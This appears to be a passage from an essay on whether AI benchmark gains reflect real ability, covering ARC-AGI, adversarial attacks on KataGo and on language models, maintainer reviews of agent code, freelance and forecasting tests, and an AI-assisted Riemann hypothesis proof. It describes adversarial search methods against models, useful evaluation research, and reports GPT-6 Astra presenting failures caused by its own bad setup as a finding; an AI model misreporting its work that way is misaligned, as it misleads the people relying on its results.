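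The harness accounts for much of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but it doesn't explain the rise in scores under the Standard harness. That rise must come from better models, practice on similar games, or both, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. Human-level play with no more practice than people need would count against the view that high scores mostly reflect coverage. Astra meets that description if only its moves in the game count as practice, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what it had practised before.

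### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize accepts that this leaves out much of the real world's complexity. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. ARC-AGI-4 is aimed at what the organisers call the "invention gap", tasks that require a new idea and not only known ones. ARC Prize also says it is looking at how to test open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems.

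Such tasks will be harder to score. A program can recognise a winning position in a game, but an invention has to be judged on both novelty and usefulness, and it may have only one of them. Developers could also train models against any fixed checker that recognises good inventions.

The first scores on ARC-AGI-4 won't show why scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, because a model could be excellent at learning games and still be poor at inventing. A more direct test would keep the demands of ARC-AGI-3 but change its format. The designers could replace the coloured grid and seven controls with text descriptions or sounds, for instance, and test people and models on the day of release, preserving each model's reasoning between moves. Models trained mainly on grid games should do much worse than they do now, while people new to both formats should do about equally well on both if the designers have matched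 the difficulty.

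## Whether a deliberate search finds failures that averages hide

A novelty test uses tasks meant to be new to every system, while in an adversarial test someone searches for tasks that a particular system gets wrong. This search can find weaknesses that average scores hide, because a system that is right nearly all the time may still lose to anyone who knows where it fails.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

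In most out-of-distribution tests, the tester picks a new source of tasks without knowing how the system will do on it. Under adversarial distribution shift, the tester chooses, from a permitted set of changes, the ones that make the system do worst, so the new source depends on the system being tested.

Let x be a task, C(x) the set of versions that the tester may make of it, and r a score that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

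average-case accuracy = average over tasks x of [the average of r over C(x)]

worst-case accuracy = average over tasks x of [the lowest r in C(x)].

A task counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the system gets every permitted version right.

Suppose a program adds long numbers correctly unless the digits in each of the last two columns add up to nine, as in 3,427 + 1,572. One in ten pairs of digits adds up to nine, so this happens in 1/10 × 1/10 = 1% of random sums, and the program's average-case accuracy is 99%. But if an opponent chooses the second number, they can trigger the fault whatever the first number is, so the program's worst-case accuracy is 0%.

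A low worst-case accuracy doesn't always mean the program has such a fault. Suppose another program gets a random 1% of sums wrong. If the tester can try 500 versions of each task, the chance that the program gets every version of a given task right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. Its average and worst-case accuracies are almost the same as the first program's, but nobody could predict which sum it will get wrong next. Worst-case accuracy also falls as the tester tries more versions, so it means little unless the tester reports how large the search was.

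### Sentence pairs built to break a shortcut

A tester who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can write items on which that shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. If the second sentence is "The actor paid the judge", this shortcut gives the right answer when the first is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong answer when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge".

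The training data favoured this shortcut. In MNLI, the standard dataset for the task, 2,158 training examples supported it and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut based on words like "not".

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs. The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models that had done well on MNLI's own test, including BERT, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would score 50%. Averaging the two halves would give roughly 50%, which would make the models look as if they were guessing when they were consistently applying a wrong rule.

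BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But other research had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the problem. BERT therefore probably had much of the grammatical information it needed but had not learned to use it for this task.

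HANS is old, and the models tested on it were small, but the weakness lasted for some time. OPT 30B, released three years later, scored at chance on PAWS, whose sentence pairs also share most of their words.

### Writing items until a model fails

People can also search for failures without a theory about which shortcut the model is using. In adversarial data collection, a person writes an item, sees the model's answer, and keeps trying until the model gets one wrong. Other people then answer that item without seeing the intended answer, and the collectors discard it if those answers don't match the intended one. The collectors can then train the model on the failures and repeat the process on the retrained model.

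A deliberate search, in which people write test items to make a model fail, can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought of. But a writer who finds a trick that works has an incentive to reuse it, so a large collection may contain only a few distinct weaknesses. The model's score on the collection is also uninformative, because the writers kept only items it got wrong. The number of attempts writers need to find each failure is more useful. A model that fails on every third attempt is weaker than one that fails on every three-hundredth, even though both score zero on the items collected against them.

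### How researchers trained an opponent for KataGo

The best-studied adversarial search is against KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses both to look ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it looks ahead before each move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

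Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo:

1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and only the adversary learned from the games.
2. When looking ahead, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that plays itself can assume that its opponent thinks as it does, but here that assumption would have been wrong.
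3. The adversary began with random settings against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions that looked further ahead.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, and the adversary could make only legal moves.

Their first adversary exploited a technicality: it got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. This is weak evidence about KataGo's understanding of the game, and with a simple ban on such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

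Wang and colleagues repeated the training against KataGo with the ban in place, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring if it acted in time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often one move before.

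The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary to find this weakness took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, but the weakness was easy to exploit once found.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any person or machine.

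The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single rating of playing strength can describe these results, because it would have to place the adversary both above KataGo and below the amateurs. Miller and colleagues' account of rankings among image classifiers also allowed for deliberately chosen exceptions.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but a player this weak should never win. People have also beaten both programs, and two others, by using the ring attack by hand.

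### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later added positions that Go players had found online, a form of adversarial data collection, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary almost entirely stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

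Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program, trained with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

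| Network attacked | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
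| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on attacks protected it against those attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three defences. After nine rounds of this training, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The attacks used rings of stones that differed in size and in the shape of the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately.

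The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually work, if researchers find a way to produce them with less computing power.

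A more recent design mixes convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that this reduced an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% and made the network better at judging rings. Earlier defences also looked good until someone trained a new adversary against them, so this one needs the same test.

Ordinary play reveals little about the ring weakness. In July 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 (Seoul Shinmun, *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승*, 2026). He lost the first game, won the second in four hours and fifty minutes with a two-stone head start (Seoul Shinmun, *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리*, 2026), and won the third by avoiding fights and concentrating on territory. Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and still won, because the ring attack doesn't require playing better Go than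 KataGo.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the version Shin played. However, KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which has entries from 2025, still describes Go networks in general as relatively weak at handling very large groups and races between groups to capture each other.

### Whether KataGo lacks a concept

Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network may judge whether a group is safe by passing information between neighbouring stones, which works on ordinary groups but fails on large ones. The developer blamed the convolutional design, but the vision transformer's losses count against that part of the explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program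 that plays only itself may never learn what both sides overlook.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the same experiments, suggests that some of the later attacks exploit KataGo's limited look-ahead rather than a missing concept, by setting up a disaster too many moves away for the network to detect. This explanation fits the attack whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo had eight times as many visits. It fits the original ring attack less well, since that attack still usually won against ten million visits. KataGo seems to have both weaknesses, and only the original attack is strong evidence of a missing concept.

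The "gift" attack is harder to classify. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it has the information. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

These results partly support the view that high scores mostly reflect what training covered. KataGo rarely meets such rings when it plays itself, and it got better at handling the variants that its developers added. But by 2024 it had trained on many examples of rings and still lost to new ones, so adding examples of the general type did not provide enough coverage.

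### Automated searches on coding and reasoning tests

Adversarial search is most convincing where a computer can check that a failure is real. *CodeHacker* (2026), the strongest recent example, applies it to competitive programming. A correct program must work for every valid input, but a benchmark can test only some of them. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, twenty random tests have a 0.2% chance of finding it.

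CodeHacker uses language models to write inputs that break a particular program. For example, an input might contain a branching structure designed to make the program call itself as many times as possible. The search exposed wrong programs that standard benchmarks had accepted, so models' scores on those benchmarks were too high. Reasoning models were much better than other models at finding such inputs, and models that trained on the harder tests improved.

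A program that fails on any valid input is wrong by the rules of the task, so deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail is not a problem here. But the search tests the program, not the model that wrote it. A model may have understood the problem well and overlooked one rare case, and CodeHacker's stricter scores don't distinguish this from choosing the wrong algorithm.

*AdverMCTS* (2026) uses a similar search while a model is still writing its program. One agent looks for solutions and another looks for tests that break them. Without the second agent, the model had often written a correct program, but the few public tests couldn't distinguish it from wrong ones. Some failures on coding benchmarks therefore come from choosing a wrong program when the model has also written a correct one.

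Searches that change the question are harder to interpret, because a rewording that hurts one model can apparently help another. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) reworded coding problems in ways designed to mislead models without changing the task. Some models did much worse, but others did better when the problem came with a story.

Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, altered 45 prompts automatically until Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, failed. The search succeeded on all 45. A panel of three automatic judges confirmed the failures, and pairs of judges agreed 80–87% of the time. That sounds reliable, but the judges answered "failure" in 90–97% of cases. Two judges who each said "failure" 92% of the time at random would agree on

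0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of cases.

Khandelwal reports that the judges agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, and recommends looking at each category separately. The judges never disagreed about the reasoning prompts, but they split on a third of the prompts that tested whether the model followed instructions. The reasoning failures are therefore more credible, though there were only 15 reasoning prompts. The attacks also worked on the larger Llama 3.3 70B in a test of 15 confirmed prompts, which suggests that at least some of them don't depend on a small model's quirks.

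Errors in judging matter more when the search is automated. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of good answers as failures, a search that tries 200 versions of a question will very probably find at least one such mistake and report it as a failure of the model.

### When a found failure reveals a missing concept

People who see these results as evidence of missing concepts can point out that KataGo and the models tested on HANS made errors that a person with the relevant concept would easily avoid. The errors also followed a pattern. Someone who understood the word-overlap shortcut could predict which sentence pairs BERT would get wrong, and Pelrine could beat KataGo repeatedly.

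Sceptics reply that any system looks bad if one keeps only its failures. Testers can check whether the failures are random by running the failed questions again. Suppose a model randomly gets 1% of 10,000 questions wrong and the tester keeps those 100. On a second attempt, the model should get about 99 of them right. If it lacks a concept that the questions require, it will get most of them wrong again. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question will repeat its errors in either case, so the tester should also write new questions of the same supposed difficulty.

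Another objection is that people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. Veerabadran and colleagues, whom Tseng and colleagues cite, found in 2023 that subtle adversarial changes to images influence human as well as machine perception. Nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a person, so we don't know how many human weaknesses such a search would find. This is a good reason not to conclude from one exploitable weakness that a system understands nothing.

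It is less persuasive as a defence of KataGo. People can learn to avoid the ring attack from a short explanation and then handle its variants, while KataGo trained on examples for over a year and still lost to new variants. A fair comparison would therefore measure how much practice people and machines each need to correct a failure, and whether the correction carries over to similar cases. By that standard, KataGo's grasp of large groups was shallow, even though its play in normal games is superhuman.

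The sceptics are clearly right about comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of questions wrong, independently. If a tester keeps only the questions that A gets wrong, A will score 0% and B about 90%, although they are equally good. The filter in GSM-SEM created a milder form of this problem by favouring questions that three older models got wrong. To compare A and B fairly, the tester could search for each model's failures separately, with the same number of attempts, and report how often each search succeeded.

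Whether average-case or worst-case accuracy matters more also depends on who chooses the tasks. Someone using KataGo to review ordinary games will rarely see a ring of stones, so average-case strength is a good guide. In a match for money, an opponent could force one in nearly every game. The same risk applies to a language model that screens payments for fraud, because fraudsters will keep trying until something gets through.

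## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work and unsolved problems

Customers may want something that no benchmark measures. Benchmark builders favour tasks that a program can score, but in most jobs a program can score only part of what matters. Software shows the difference well, because the same code can go through automatic tests and then a review by the people who would have to maintain it.

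### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent could not see the tests that the human programmers had written for their own solutions. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand. Four had passed every test, but the staff would not have merged any of the 15 into the project as they stood. The table shows how many solutions had each kind of problem.

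| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't do its main job correctly | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting breaks the project's rules | 73% | 75% |
| The code is wordy, fragile or hard to read | 64% | 50% |

One task asked for a function that extracts part of a text and treats each emoji as a single character. Its 26 test cases check that the function returns the right part, but they can't check whether the next programmer would understand the documentation or whether the code will be easy to change later.

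The agent's work was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a solution that passed the tests, while the maintainers had spent 1.3 hours on an average task. These numbers are very rough, since only four of the reviewed solutions passed and the 38% has a margin of error of 19 percentage points. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

### What maintainers would accept

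For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI abandoned partly because of contamination. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, but would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

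After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, so nearly a third of it came from strictness that maintainers also applied to human code. The adjusted gap may be somewhat overestimated, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human solutions.

Some of the rejected solutions passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4 got barely more approvals than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality, an improvement that a single pass rate would not have shown.

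METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. A model may also write good documentation if asked. The results therefore show what the models did under these conditions, which is what matters to someone who plans to use their code unreviewed, but they are weaker evidence of what the models could do.

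Tests can also reject solutions that work, as OpenAI found in both versions of SWE-bench. METR had maintainers review 31 solutions, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. Only one task had a solution that was wrongly rejected. For these projects, at least, most of the tests' errors raised the models' scores.

Finished projects show what happens when people can guide and correct the AI. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the work one contributor merged in a single day would have taken more than 24 hours in a small but growing share of cases. The estimates come from models and the project belongs to an AI company, but the code had to satisfy reviewers as well as tests.

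### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in 23 kinds of work including architecture, animation and game development. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The index excludes jobs that require teamwork or conversations with the client, and it uses no automatic scoring.

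An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is the share of projects for which they say yes.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' failures and incomplete work in 35.7%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

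Such a steep rise doesn't require a sudden change in the models. A client may reject an animation because of one bad scene, so a project succeeds only if every important part is good enough. Suppose a project has ten such parts and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of success is

p¹⁰.

This is 2.5% if p is 0.69 and 41.3% if p is 0.92. A model could therefore have done most of the work acceptably in 2025 while finishing almost no projects that a client would accept.

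### Comparing the gains

Scores on conventional benchmarks also rose quickly in this period, but percentage points are a poor way to compare the gains. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. That increase multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4, as would an increase from 2.5% to 3.4%. The next table therefore compares odds.

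| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Months between | Odds multiplied by | Average growth in odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 | 27 | 29% |
| SWE-bench Pro, best score | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 | 13 | 38% |
| ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus models | 37.6% | 90.4% | 7 | 16 | 48% |

The odds of success grew quickly on freelance projects, but more slowly than on the two benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from how the tests work. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same gain in capability raises the odds less on a test whose tasks vary a lot in difficulty, and freelance projects probably vary a lot. The SWE-bench Pro scores also include broken tasks and copied solutions.

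The Remote Labor Index ranks the leading models in the same order as the capabilities index. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Opus 5.5 and Astra tied for first place on the capabilities index in October, and they score about the same on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Fable 5.2 then took the lead on both indexes. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but this pattern would be expected if benchmark scores track an ability that carries over to paid work.

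### Work inside one organisation

Employees often have to find out for themselves information that a freelance brief would usually contain. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether models could do this in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees' work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over.

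The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

A person still had to check everything. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but put so much into a chart that the chart was hard to read. Both models did better at clearly defined tasks such as programming and data analysis.

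These results are closer to the freelance scores than they look. Astra succeeds on about 21% of freelance projects. A model with that success rate would fail all 11 of Epoch AI's tasks about 7% of the time (0.79¹¹), even if they were only as hard as the freelance projects. Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the scores low, so they understate how much of Epoch AI's work a model can do.

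Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard when Hong tested them in November. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its release, similarly reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its work was often at the level of a human expert but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe and presumably harder to test for.

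### Questions about the future

Unlike old projects and reviews of them, the answer to a question about next month's election can't leak into training data, because nobody knows it yet. A forecaster may still rely on patterns learned from thousands of similar questions, such as how often governments survive votes of no confidence, or on other people's published predictions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, then compared the two on the same questions. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question.

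Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it).

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it about 59.8%. A score of −20 would mean the bots gave it 49%.

The result is effectively a tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The p-value also implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either side. This range is too wide to show that the bots have caught up exactly, but it excludes a deficit as large as those of 2025.

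The bots' progress was not steady. They scored −8.9 at the end of 2024, fell to their two worst results, −17.7 and −20.0, in the first two quarters of 2025, and reached −1.25 by spring 2026. Different questions in each season may explain some of this variation. The change from spring to summer 2026 could easily be chance.

Although the bot and professional teams tied, four of the ten professionals individually ranked above all the bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The tie shows what the best systems can do, and a bot chosen at random would give much worse forecasts.

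Other results point the same way. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, retracts a year-old view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents performed statistically indistinguishably from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville reports that in August bots took five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest.

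Accurate forecasting is evidence of a skill that works on new cases, at least when the new questions resemble past ones. A forecasting model also has to give a probability before it can check the answer, whereas a coding agent can run its code and try again.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

No training set contains the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem, just as none contains the answer to a question about the future. If an AI system helps to solve such a problem, a leaked test item cannot explain the result. Mathematicians can usually check the solution immediately, without having to wait for events as forecasters do.

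The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size can't stray far from a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

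Claude worked on the Riemann Hypothesis repeatedly over months under expert guidance, according to a description relayed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the mathematics and steered the work towards a setting where two ideas could be combined. Alpöge also says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

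Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an independent check at the University of Waterloo:

1. Rubinstein compared the theorems as Lean states them with the usual statement of the hypothesis, because a perfect proof of the wrong statement would be useless.
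2. The computer compiled all 175,187 files and listed the assumptions behind the theorems. It found only Lean's three standard axioms.
3. Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step, went through every file again.
4. A second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

None of the checks found an error, and the Lean community certified the proof the day after its release. Rubinstein later confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines. The checks show that the proof is correct, but not why it works. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language.

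Torres reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a human attempt, a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. The draft had no complete formal proof for a computer to check, so readers had to look for mistakes in the argument themselves.

### What a solved problem shows about depth

A lookup table of earlier proofs could not have produced this one, so it is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. However, Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to say how much credit Claude deserves.

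This example is weaker evidence against the view that success depends on dense coverage in the training data. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and Claude had presumably read much of that literature. Finding a new combination of known ideas takes more than copying the nearest example, and the combination can be very valuable, but it doesn't show how well the model would do in a field with little written material.

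The ability to check answers also changes what a success means. Suppose a system has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof at each attempt. With a reliable checker and 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

The same system would be almost useless for a task in which it had one attempt and nobody could recognise the right answer. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof requires considerable mathematical skill, because a system that tried random steps would never reach the end of a long argument. But solving a problem after an extensive search is weak evidence that the system would solve a similar one reliably.

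A result is easier to credit to the model when people gave it less guidance. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them produced with a single prompt each, according to Torres. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems tried. Solving 377 would be a 38% success rate if OpenAI tried 1,000 problems, but less than 0.4% if it tried 100,000.

Companies also have more reason to announce successes than failures. In its launch material for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic mentions two open problems in theoretical physics that the model solved. Adversarial testing has the opposite bias, since testers keep only the failures. One solved problem is enough to show that AI can help solve a very hard problem, but announced successes are a poor guide to how likely AI is to solve the next one, because failed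 attempts may go unreported.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this selection by fixing the problems in advance. Its *Third Batch* (2026) describes ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, with proofs of at most 12 pages. Each AI system got one attempt at each problem without further help, although it could search internally as much as its harness allowed. About 30 experts then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

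Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the previous round, in June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Ten problems give only a rough success rate, and mathematicians had already shown that each had a fairly short proof. Still, solving most of a fixed list of unpublished problems is better evidence of a dependable skill than a larger number of solutions picked from an unknown number of attempts.

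### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

AI has made some of its most striking progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that a "growing chasm" separates performance on these tasks from performance on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results. In their own open-ended tests, frontier agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them.

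There is good evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Maintainers approved fewer solutions than passed the automatic tests, and Epoch AI's staff found the models worse at tasks involving judgement. One would also expect such a gap from training that rewards only checkable results.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. METR found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field when they were released. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap seemed to shrink. The newest models in the study were from 2025.

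Nor does slower progress in percentage points show that one ability is falling further behind. Suppose that success on both kinds of task follows the same S-shaped curve, and that open-ended work always trails by two units of log odds. As the models improve, the scores might go through these stages:

| Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 73% | 27% | 46 |
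| 95% | 73% | 22 |

The gap grows and then shrinks although the lag never changes. Anyone who measured only the first two stages would see a growing chasm.

The Remote Labor Index is the clearest evidence that AI can improve quickly at work that has no automatic checker. People judge the results, and the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. Forecasting is an intermediate case, since events eventually settle each question but the model can't test its answer beforehand. Bots nearly closed a 20-point gap in forecasting in about a year. Neither result fits a simple rule that AI advances only where it can check its work.

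Kapoor and colleagues could reply that a freelance brief and a forecasting question both specify what the model should produce, while a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking. Astra's failed pilot experiment fits that distinction, because the model had to notice that its own setup made the result meaningless. But the rejected papers come from a single round of tests, so they show only that agents were not yet good at open-ended research, not whether progress there was lagging behind progress on verifiable research tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and a rising acceptance rate would count against their claim if it kept pace with progress on verifiable tasks.
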